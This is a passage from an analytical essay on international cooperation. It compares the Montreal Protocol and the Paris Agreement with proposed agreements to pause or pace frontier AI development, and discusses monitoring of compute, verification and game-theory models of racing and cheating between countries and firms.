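The second explanation is that CFC producers were developing substitutes. In the 1970s a senior executive of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone loss was "purely speculative". By 1986 DuPont and other American producers had made progress on substitutes, and DuPont supported an international freeze. It also wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that production would not move to countries outside the treaty. Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries fought strict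 limits until it too saw a market for substitutes.

Regulation had helped create those substitutes. American consumers had cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half after the first warnings, and the government banned most uses of CFCs in sprays in 1978. American producers then had less to lose from an international limit and more reason to look for alternatives. Sunstein considers their exact motives unclear, since CFCs were not very profitable and the companies also had reputations to protect. The substitutes turned out to be cheaper than governments had expected when they signed the treaty.

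Carbon dioxide was a much larger problem. Limiting it affects "virtually every aspect of economic activity" (The Foreign Service Journal, 2010). Jehn points out that the companies that made CFCs sold many other products, whereas fossil fuel companies would have little else to sell.

Self-interest best explains why governments changed sides between the two treaties. The United States pushed for strict limits on CFCs while Britain and France resisted. A decade later, Europe wanted strict limits on greenhouse gases and the United States resisted. This reversal makes it hard to argue that one side cares more about the environment or international law.

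None of the three explanations is enough by itself. Cheap substitutes kept the cost to the United States at $21 billion, which partly explains why it was willing to act alone. They also made it easier for other countries to accept the treaty than to face trade restrictions. The treaty's design mattered most for countries that would otherwise have waited, and for preventing production from moving abroad.

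The ozone treaty also covered the pesticide methyl bromide, which studies suggested was fairly easy to replace. But American farmers lobbied hard to keep it and, as Jehn describes, won an exemption for cases in which a ban would cause "significant market disruption". The exemption delayed the phase-out by several years, and the predicted disruption never came. A well-designed treaty and an available substitute were not enough to overcome a determined domestic lobby, much as Aklin and Mildenberger's account of climate politics would lead us to expect.

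### Which conditions hold for AI

AI has few producers, which makes it more like ozone than climate. The Stimson Center cites one source that counted 15 CFC manufacturers, and only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, using chips that few companies can make. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would deny those chips to countries that don't join, as the ozone treaty's Article 4 denied them CFCs. It would also restrict chipmaking equipment, as Article 4 discouraged exports of production technology.

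Cutting off chips could also prevent the leakage that undermined Kyoto. If the United States and China limited training only on their own territory, their companies could rent data centres abroad and train there, as steelmakers can move production. A limit that also counted the computing power a country's companies used abroad would be closer to Montreal's definition of consumption.

Chips are also harder to control than CFCs because most of their uses are harmless. The ozone treaty's members could eventually ban CFCs almost completely, but an AI treaty would have to let millions of chips stay in use while making sure that nobody combined too many of them for a forbidden purpose.

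The biggest difference from the ozone treaty is that an AI treaty would limit something that has no substitute. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas kept it cold. Existing or more specialised AI systems might likewise satisfy many users. But a government that wants superintelligence for military dominance wants the capability the treaty would forbid.

DuPont could expect to sell a substitute for CFCs after a ban, but it is less clear what OpenAI or Anthropic would sell in place of more capable AI. In this respect, they are more like the fossil fuel companies. A freeze might still suit some AI companies, because they could keep selling their current systems without paying to train new ones, and newcomers could not overtake them. Their investors, who have paid for much faster growth, would probably disagree.

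In the example from the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leading country wants an AI limit enough to act alone, as the United States did on ozone. It would pause even if its rival raced. If the laggard raced instead of pausing too, it would gain 0.09 and the leader would lose 0.37, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. A payment of, say, 0.2 from the leader to the laggard for pausing would leave both better off, as the ozone fund did. But the leader would have to be able to check that the laggard had stopped, because a laggard that took the payment and kept racing in secret might win, while a country that took CFC money and cheated could damage the ozone layer only a little.

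The United States would also gain much less time by acting alone on AI than on ozone. On the EPA's projections, American cuts in CFCs would still have made a clear difference in 2050, more than 60 years after the treaty. An American pause in AI might gain only the six months that Scher and colleagues estimate. The ozone treaty could start with a 50 per cent cut and grow stricter over the following decades because the damage built up slowly. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a few months could decide the AI race, there might not be time to strengthen an AI treaty that started as modestly.

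## What have the Paris Agreement's voluntary pledges achieved?

Kyoto's first targets ran only to 2012, and governments hoped to negotiate a successor in Copenhagen in December 2009. They could not agree on which countries should have binding targets. On the last night, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short accord among themselves. Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a few others objected, and because UN climate conferences decide by consensus, the meeting could only "take note" of the accord.

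The accord nevertheless contained the idea behind the Paris Agreement, which was to have each country set its own target. Most large emitters did so within weeks, including China and India, which had no targets under Kyoto. Governments brought these pledges into the UN process a year later and made the method permanent in Paris in December 2015.

### Publicity in place of penalties

Every member of the Paris Agreement has to submit a national target but has no legal duty to meet it. In the final hours of the Paris talks, American officials noticed that one clause said rich countries "shall" set targets for their whole economies, and had the word changed to "should". A binding target would probably have needed the approval of the Senate, which had opposed the Kyoto Protocol before it was signed.

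Members report regularly on their emissions, and experts review the reports. Every five years they assess their progress together, and each member then submits a new target that is supposed to go further than its last. A compliance committee can advise a country that falls behind, but cannot fine it or restrict its trade.

The Paris Agreement's pledge-and-review method relies on embarrassment. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this method in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016), in which groups set a collective target and each player pledged an amount and then contributed. The prospect of a review led players to set higher targets and pledge more, but it had little effect on how much they contributed.

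Governments have more to fear from a bad review than students do, because governments answer to voters and sometimes to judges. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's climate law, which refers to the Paris temperature goal, was too vague about emissions cuts after 2030, and parliament tightened the law. Such pressure works only where courts are independent and the public cares about the target.

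### Weak promises, mostly kept

The usual measure of progress is how much the world will have warmed by 2100, compared with pre-industrial times. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) puts the projections from around 2015 at 3 to 3.5°C. e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* gives a more dramatic starting point, "as much as 5 degrees", but that was an upper bound. UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Reports have since projected:

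| Year of report | If countries follow current policies | If they meet their pledges in full |
|---|---|---|
| **2024** | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| **2025** | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| **2026** | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The improvement in 2025 was smaller than it looks. According to the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), a change of method accounted for 0.1°C of it, and the American withdrawal from Paris would cancel another 0.1°C. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that projected warming under the pledges rose again in 2026. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist who worked on the UNEP report, blames this mainly on the United States rolling back its climate policies. Rogelj (2026) adds that warming would be 2.1°C if countries also met their long-term net-zero goals.

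Projected warming under the pledges and under current policies now differs by only 0.2°C. Even if every government kept its promises, warming would far exceed the Paris goal of well below 2°C, so most of the shortfall comes from pledges that were too small. UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), compares the promised cuts with the cuts needed, all measured from 2025 levels.

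| Cut in global emissions | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pledges met in full** | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| **Needed to stay below 2°C** | 11% | 24% |
| **Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100** | 18% | 45% |

The last row assumes that warming will first peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C, because UNEP no longer thinks the world can avoid clearly passing 1.5°C. This easier benchmark makes the gap look smaller, because the pledges for 2035 fall 16 billion tonnes short of the new path but would have fallen 25 billion tonnes short of the old one.

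Many countries need stronger policies to meet even these pledges. Those on track have typically chosen targets that allow far more emissions than they were already heading for, according to Rogelj. Russia did much the same under Kyoto. China, the largest emitter, pledged in September 2025 to cut emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from a future peak, Dawn reported, but did not say how high that peak would be.

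This is close to what we would expect from the example with adjustable cuts, in which countries pledge only what they would have done anyway. Real governments probably do somewhat more, but nobody can observe what a country would have done out of self-interest alone.

### The treaty or the solar panel?

Global greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024. They grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If they had kept growing at the earlier rate after 2015, emissions in 2025 would have been about 5 billion tonnes higher.

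The Global Carbon Project, an international team of scientists, expects carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, though its estimates range from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent (Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026)). Part of the expected drop comes from the conflict with Iran, which disrupted oil supplies. Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, are still rising, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes (Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026)).

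It is hard to say how much of the slowdown is due to the Paris Agreement. Researchers could estimate Kyoto's effect by comparing countries with and without targets, but nearly every country joined Paris, so there is no comparison group. UNEP thinks the agreement played a key role in lowering the projections and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Bill Hare, head of the think tank Climate Analytics, thinks it "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations". Both have long supported the UN process, and neither claim comes with an estimate of what would have happened without the agreement.

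The timing gives reason to doubt how much the 2015 agreement did to make clean energy cheaper. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that the cost of electricity from large new solar plants fell by more than half between 2010 and 2015. By 2023 it was about 90 per cent below its 2010 level. Battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and about $115 in 2024, according to the research company BloombergNEF. Germany and a few other countries had subsidised solar power since the early 2000s, when it was very expensive, and Chinese factories grew to supply them. China now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's panels. Its reasons for building that industry included exports, cleaner air and less dependence on imported fuel, which had little to do with a climate treaty.

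Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand, and half of the emissions they avoid are in China, according to Global Carbon Budget. If China's target was weaker than the path it was already on, the target cannot have directly caused the emissions avoided there.

The treaty may still have helped indirectly. A company that expects every government to tighten its targets every five years has more reason to build a battery factory, and each new factory lowers prices. But solar and wind have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, which suggests that this growth did not depend on governments keeping to their plans. At most, the evidence supports the claim that Paris sped up a change already under way, by an amount nobody has measured well.

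### When restraint gets cheaper

Cheaper technology can remove the dilemma without a treaty. If it lowers the cost of restraint in the ten-country game from 3.5 to 0.9, the benefit of 1 that each country gets from its own restraint exceeds the cost. Each country then does better by holding back, whatever the others do.

Lowering the cost of restraint may not bring steady progress. In Barrett's treaty model of ten countries, four join when restraint costs 3.5, but only two join when it costs 1.5, because two are then enough to make the treaty worth keeping. The total gain to all ten countries falls from 26 to 17, then jumps to 91 once the cost reaches 0.9.

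When countries can choose how much to cut, falling costs help more steadily but never remove the dilemma. If technology halves the cost of every cut, each of the ten countries cuts 2 units on its own instead of 1. The cut that would be best for them jointly also doubles, from 10 units each to 20. Emissions fall, but each country still makes only a tenth of that cut.

The real world seems to be a mixture of the two. Where solar power costs less than coal, a country can save money by cutting emissions, whatever other countries promise. Clean steel and clean long-distance flights still cost more than the polluting versions, so in those sectors countries have as much incentive to free-ride as before. That could explain why emissions growth slowed while the pledges stayed at a third or less of what the 1.5°C path requires.

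### The American exit

President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. American emissions have not jumped as a result, but most of the damage from abandoned policies will appear later. Global Carbon Budget projects that US emissions will fall by 1.3 per cent in 2026, mainly because coal use is falling after rising the year before.

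Other governments kept making pledges after the United States gave notice of withdrawal, whereas players in the simple repeated game respond to a breach by giving up restraint themselves. China announced its new target eight months after the notice, and about two-thirds of all countries had submitted new pledges by October 2026. Global Carbon Budget projects that emissions will fall in 2026 in the European Union and Japan but rise by 4.4 per cent in India. The pledges did not collapse, though some might have been stronger if the United States had stayed in.

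The agreement's survival after a country left seems encouraging for voluntary agreements, and it fits Aklin and Mildenberger's view that governments pay little attention to what others do. It fits equally well with the explanation that each country may have pledged only what it wanted to do anyway, and so had no sacrifice to withdraw when another country left. Members of an AI treaty that required real restraint would have such a sacrifice to withdraw, and more reason to do so if the country that left could come to dominate the rest.

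### Antalya and the power to say no

The 2026 UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November without agreement on its main political text. The chairs had wanted a "cover decision", an overall statement of how countries would respond to climate change. Saudi Arabia and Russia led a group that resisted any mention of phasing out fossil fuels, while a bloc of 130 countries, including the EU's members, refused to sign a text that left it out (Worland 2026, *The Failed U.N. COP31 Deal Reveals a New Reality for Climate Action*).

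The chairs proposed a text that left out fossil fuels, then one with a veiled reference to a phase-out, but neither satisfied the EU, Panama or the Marshall Islands. The conference also failed to adopt a proposed global goal for electrification, which might have led to the replacement of many diesel cars and gas boilers (The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026)). Countries also disagreed over money. Meena Raman of the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, accused the EU of hypocrisy for demanding a move away from fossil fuels while refusing to discuss paying for it.

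Members of the UN climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they need consensus, which is hard to reach among nearly 200 countries. If each of 195 countries independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance of all accepting it would be about 14 per cent. A chair can sometimes ignore a lone objector, as the Mexican chair did with Bolivia in Cancún in 2010, but cannot ignore a group of oil exporters or 130 other countries.

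The rule gives the most power to the countries that are happy with the status quo. The oil exporter in the ten-country game loses when anyone else holds back, so it is better off if a conference fails. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member. A vote in Antalya could have produced a stronger text, but Saudi Arabia would have kept selling oil.

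News reports compared the outcome in Antalya to Copenhagen, but several veterans of the talks reject the comparison in Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2026). Most of these conferences have ended without a cover decision, and Antalya did adopt other decisions, including some on help for workers who lose their jobs in the move to clean energy, whereas Copenhagen failed to achieve its purpose. Farhana Yamin, a lawyer who has advised the Marshall Islands, is more pessimistic. Countries in Copenhagen disagreed about which legal agreement to have, but she thinks some in Antalya did not want to carry out commitments they had already made.

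Worland argues that the lack of another accord does not mean countries have stopped working on climate change. Much evidence supports this. Factories kept making solar panels after the talks broke down, and nine days after the breakdown EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to extend their carbon border charge. But action outside the talks happens mostly where it is cheap or where one large market can impose it. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others raised theirs by 7.2 billion.

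An AI agreement would not need 195 signatures to start. If the United States and China negotiated it between themselves, only those two countries could veto it, and only a country able to build the most advanced systems could use the oil exporters' tactic.

### Could safety research make restraint cheaper?

Progress on climate has been most encouraging where technology achieved what diplomacy could not. The nearest equivalent for AI would be research that lets developers make a system safe without losing much speed or usefulness.

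The race model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how this might help. With two teams, and both µ and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster was 50 per cent. If research halves the capability a team must give up for each unit of safety, from one unit to half a unit, then cutting corners gains a team half as much. The safety level at which teams stop cutting doubles, from µ/(en) to 2µ/(en), so both teams choose full safety. With five teams, the risk falls only from 80 to 60 per cent.

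AI developers who distrust each other and have signed no agreement will still use a safer method if it benefits them, just as rival countries will use cheap solar panels. Because the method is in each developer's own interest, no inspectors are needed.

But safety research can also make racing more attractive. In the earlier race between two countries, joint restraint was possible at a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe but not at 5 per cent. If better safety methods cut the risk from 20 to 5 per cent, a truce worth 0 to each country breaks down, both race and each gets −4.5. If the two would have raced anyway, the same research improves their payoff from −18 to −4.5. Whether the research helps depends on how likely the countries were to agree to a truce without it. On the evidence so far, I would not expect a truce, so the research looks worth having.

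Solar panels got cheaper as factories made more of them, which made it easier for countries to cut emissions. Ordinary progress in AI makes restraint harder, because the technology that improves with use and investment is the one a treaty would limit. If more capable systems doubled the value of winning to 20, the risk needed to make joint restraint possible would rise from 10 to about 18 per cent. More capable systems may also do more harm if they escape control, and if the harm doubled too, the threshold would stay at 10 per cent. The computing power needed for a given level of ability also keeps falling, which makes cheating easier.

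One well-known safety method has already had both effects. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems using people's judgements of how the systems behaved, partly in the hope of making advanced systems safer. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT helpful and polite enough for the public, and ChatGPT's success drew more money and companies into the race.

The history of solar power suggests that a country or company leading in AI might pay for safety research that benefits everyone. German households paid high prices for early solar electricity, and the whole world got cheaper panels. An AI leader could similarly publish its safety methods, and even a reckless rival would have reason to adopt any that didn't slow it down, though it would still be tempted to skip those that did.

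## Can a secret advance be seen and answered in time?

A party to a limit on AI development could secretly break it. Retaliation, mutual trust and treaty penalties all depend on the other parties finding out in time. Domestic companies that oppose the limit can always argue that the rival is probably cheating. Members of the ozone treaty have already dealt with a secret breach.

### Five years to notice a banned chemical

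The Montreal Protocol's members had to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment still leaked it, but scientists expected those emissions to shrink. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere, announced that CFC-11 emissions had grown. According to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, emissions in 2014 to 2016 were more than 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, above the average for 2002 to 2012.

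Remote measuring stations around the world showed that somebody was probably making CFC-11, but not who. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used data from two stations closer to the source, in South Korea and Japan, and modelled how the wind had carried the gas to them. It traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has located the rest, because too few stations stand near other possible sources.

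China stepped up inspections but found far less illegal production than the air measurements implied. Even so, emissions fell fast, according to NOAA (2021) estimates.

| Thousand tonnes of CFC-11 a year | 2008–2012 | Peak years, from 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World** | 56 | 70 | 52 |
| **Eastern China** | 7 | 15 | 5 |

NOAA expects the damage to ozone to be limited if the fall in emissions lasts. Much of the illegal CFC-11 is probably still inside insulating foam and will leak out for years, but it should add less than 2.5 per cent to the chlorine in the atmosphere.

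Emissions began to rise after 2012, more than five years before the announcement. A 2020 review, *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, nevertheless calls the detection quick. That is fair for ozone, because the damage builds up slowly and a factory that makes illegal foam earns some money but gains no power over other countries. The Chinese government could also shut such factories without giving up anything it valued. But a government might run a secret AI project itself, and a five-year delay in detecting it could be far too long.

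Even the ozone treaty's monitoring is not secure. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* describes an unexpected rise in emissions of a CFC substitute. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

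### What inspectors could check

AI development doesn't release a gas that would reveal it, but a large project needs many chips, a building to house them and enough electricity for a town. Few companies can make the chips, so governments could track who buys them. Satellites can photograph large data centres and detect their heat.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reviewed the options in August 2026. Meters could record a data centre's power use, which gives clues about whether it is training a new system or serving customers. Secure components in the chips could confirm how their owner uses them. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the computations to check that the results match what the owner declared. Both sides could also let an AI system they trust examine secret material and report only whether there had been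 a breach, after which its memory would be wiped.

None of these methods is mature. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on them. It recommends that the United States build a data centre designed for verification and hold contests in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements without getting caught. It also cites Project Vela, an American research programme that developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests.

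The available verification methods affect what kind of limit countries could agree on. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off far more easily than they can confirm that it runs only permitted work. IFP therefore warns that without better methods, an agreement on pacing might in practice have to be an agreement to pause.

Some activities would remain very hard to check. A few researchers can look for better training methods using a small number of chips. From outside, AI systems that write software for customers may look much like AI systems that write software for their own successors. Inspections of declared data centres also reveal nothing about undeclared ones. IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the work of finding those, as they do with nuclear material.

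### When inspection is itself a threat

A country might refuse inspection even if it had no plan to cheat. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about the host country's aircraft, ships or factories. But the same AI model may plan deliveries for a retailer and supplies for an army. To find out what it is for, inspectors might need to see its code, training data and how its owner uses it, and a rival could exploit all three.

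Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections thorough enough to be useful would expose too much. They suggest that leading states and companies should instead agree to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. That might help limit AI weapons, but a civilian company could still build a superintelligence.

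Their objection applies most strongly to rules about what an AI system is for. To check a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors need to know how much computing a country does, which reveals less. The methods IFP describes are designed to reveal even less, but no government has yet had to decide whether to trust them.

Even a list of data centres has military value. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, names concealment as one way to protect AI projects from a preventive attack. A country that declares its sites to a rival gives up some of that protection.

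Without an agreement, knowing more about rivals can even make a race more dangerous, as it did in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. Inspection is most useful when paired with a limit that both sides want to keep.

### How much delay restraint can survive

In most of the race models described earlier, each side chooses only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change how fast they advance at any moment, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. If it goes further, a disaster may happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

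Suppose safety advances at half of full speed. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 40 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 per cent a year. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20 per cent a year. If both pace themselves to match safety, profits grow by 10 per cent a year without any risk. Suppose also that the risk is the same however far the firms get ahead of safety. The model then has three ranges:

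| Risk of disaster while ahead of safety | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing only |
| 10% to 20% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing only |

When the risk of disaster is below 10 per cent, both firms prefer racing to pacing together, so they face no dilemma. The public may well disagree, because the firms in the model count a disaster only as lost profit. Between 10 and 20 per cent, the firms face something like a stag hunt. Above 20 per cent, a leader does better to slow down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. At half speed it gives up 20 per cent of growth a year, which is less than the risk it avoids.

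Faster safety research favours pacing. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the boundaries would fall from 10 and 20 per cent to 5 and 10 per cent. In an earlier example, safety research ended a truce by making a race less dangerous. Here it also lets careful firms move faster, so they give up less by pacing.

All this assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until it releases a system to the public. A firm that secretly races for a year while its rival paces gets half a year ahead. Once the rival notices, it can race too, but only at the same speed, so the cheat keeps its lead.

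In the lowest range, pacing fails whatever the delay, and in the highest it survives any delay. In the middle range there is a longest delay that pacing can survive. Their formula gives these results for the same example if the firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year:

| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
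| 15% | 3.1 years |
| 18% | 7.1 years |

The figures are invented, but they show how strongly the answer can depend on the risk. The firms need to detect a secret advance within months if they only just prefer pacing, but can tolerate a delay as long as the one in the CFC-11 case if they fear a disaster more.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, work inside the company and report on unreleased systems. A firm might welcome this out of self-interest, because its rival would then have less reason to race.

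The model probably understates the problem for governments. In the model, a company that cheats earns higher profits until disaster strikes, but it never gains the power to disarm its rival. If a six-month lead brought military dominance, retaliation after a year would come too late. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but they built the model for companies.

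### The clock that runs during a pause

A pause agreement might work on its first day and fail two years later even if nobody has cheated. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower that both stop improving their systems but keep acquiring chips. A country that begins to cheat late in the pause has more computing power than one that cheats at the start, so it needs less time to catch up and the other country has less time to respond.

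Gan starts with a follower six months behind the leader. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. As the gap closes, it has less left to learn from the leader, so catching up with a leader that has stopped takes longer than six months.

Suppose the gap is 10 points. Each month, the follower's own research closes a third of a point, and learning from the leader closes 13.4 per cent of whatever gap remains. The follower gains about 1.7 points in the first month, and at that rate it would close the gap in six months. But its gains shrink as the gap narrows, to only 0.6 points a month when the gap is 2 points, so it takes 12 months to draw level.

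That is also the catch-up time at the start of the pause in Gan's main example. The example assumes that computing power doubles every six months but research capacity doubles only every year, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after a year of the pause and 5.74 months after two years, although the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

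Gan then asks how much monitoring it would take to deter a secret advance. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other fails to respond in time, but only 1 if the other notices and resumes development. If the chance of timely discovery is p, cheating has an average payoff of p + 3.2(1 − p). Cheating is then no better than keeping the agreement if p is at least 32 per cent.

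So monitoring need not be perfect. At the start of the pause, a system that took 31 months on average to discover a secret project would be just good enough. But one that took five years would have only an 18 per cent chance of finding the project within 12 months. By month 24, the average would have to be 15 months, because the window is so much shorter. Faster discovery costs more:

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from cooperating after that cost |
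|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, cooperation is worth less to each country, after monitoring costs, than the payoff of 1 from an open race, so neither would agree to continue. Even before then, monitoring that is just good enough to make cheating unprofitable on average still lets 68 per cent of attempts succeed. A government that feared for its survival would probably insist on much better odds and would have to spend more on monitoring to get them.

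The date moves a great deal when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| A country needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
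| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |

The pause in the example is due to last 36 months. With cheaper monitoring, cooperation can hold almost to the end, because a project that began after month 31.8 could not catch up before both countries were free to resume. Gan had in mind the longer pause in Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under that plan, the United States and China would stop advancing their most capable systems for five years, from 2035 to 2040.

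### What the dates depend on

These dates depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The finding that computing growth shortens the window is better supported than any particular month.

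The cost of monitoring covers money and staff, but it also leaves out the danger that Vaynman and Volpe describe, which is that a country reveals secrets to inspectors. If revealing those secrets cost as much as the monitoring, the total cost would double and the agreement could not start. Inspection methods that protect secrets could therefore matter as much as cheaper ones.

A follower may also overtake a paused leader without gaining a decisive advantage. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response does overtake the leader. But the leader resumes after 36 months with far more research capacity and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it while it lasts, for instance to attack.

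The example also assumes that a country would resume development if it caught its rival cheating. That threat may not be believable if racing is dangerous enough. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race from the start and 2.3 per cent if both complete the pause. With those figures, the leader would rather stay paused than race, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so monitoring does not deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat believable, but cooperation could then hold only until month 10.4.

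A milder danger creates the opposite problem. If development at full speed carried a 25 per cent risk, the threat would be believable from the start, but the countries would gain so little from cooperating that they would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, more danger always favours pacing. The results differ because a country that cheats successfully in Gan's game wins control over its rival, which can be worth a large risk.

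Gan takes the growth of computing power as given, but a treaty could limit the production of new chips as well as their use. The follower's catch-up time would then stop falling in the model, though in practice better training methods would probably still shorten it.

### Can the leader slow down alone?

A government can slow its own companies by law, without foreign inspectors. The question is how long it could afford to hold them back.

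The blog post *America First* suggests that slowing AI development might not require China's agreement. If Chinese developers make progress largely by training their models on the outputs of American ones, slower American progress would slow them too. The post describes this as speculation. It relies on one researcher's rough estimate of how much a Chinese model owed to American ones, and acknowledges that American companies have also adopted important techniques from Chinese laboratories.

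Gan's model supports part of this argument. In the main example, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, which is why a six-month lead allows a 12-month pause. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead would then be too strict. If the share were 41 per cent, the leader could pause for only 7.6 months, and if it were zero, for six. Nobody has measured the share, and Gan calculated it from the assumed lead and catch-up time. IFP estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind, but they could stay that close through copying, independent research or both.

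Gan also simulates how much safer the world would be under different kinds of slowdown by the leading country. The first column of results assumes that the danger ends when one country completes the most powerful kind of AI, perhaps because it can then stop the other. The second assumes that the danger continues until both have completed it.

| Chance of catastrophe | Danger ends with the first to finish | Danger lasts until both finish |
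|---|---|---|
| **Both race** | 80% | 99% |
| **Leader pauses alone for 12 months and works on safety** | 29% | 94% |
| **Leader puts 5% of its computing power into capabilities and 25% into safety** | 41% | 86% |
| **Leader slows whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling** | 97% | 99% |
| **Both pause for 24 months** | 7% | 79% |

The figures in the first column are a strong argument for acting alone. A 12-month pause by both countries would reduce the risk to 27 per cent, so the leader gets nearly the same result without an agreement. But by the end of its own pause, the leader has used up its whole lead and cannot extend the pause, whereas two cooperating countries can.

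Most of the benefit disappears in the second column. The follower in these simulations learns about safety half as fast as the leader, and its system remains dangerous whatever the leader does. Anyone who recommends that the leader slow down alone therefore has to explain why the follower's system would not cause the catastrophe later.

Steady restraint from the beginning works better than a ceiling on monthly risk. The ceiling makes the leader slow down late, when its systems are most capable. The follower then catches up, and two dangerous systems exist instead of one.

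*America First* says that American companies could slow their public releases while continuing to improve their systems in private. That would preserve the American lead and leave others less to copy. But it would also create the hidden progress that makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the slowdown was a trick.

Fudenberg and Koh also show why slowing down openly can still be a mistake for the leader. In one of their examples, the leader limits its speed to what is safe while the follower races to catch up. If the follower then does the same, both are safe permanently. If it keeps racing, the leader has gained a short period of safety but lost its lead, and ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. The follower behaves the same way in both cases until it catches up, so the leader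 cannot tell which kind of rival it faces until its lead is gone.

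## How have AI developers and governments behaved?

As of 5 December 2026, no binding limit on frontier AI development is in force anywhere. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require large developers to assess certain dangers and report serious incidents, but neither law limits how powerful a system may become or how fast a company may improve it.

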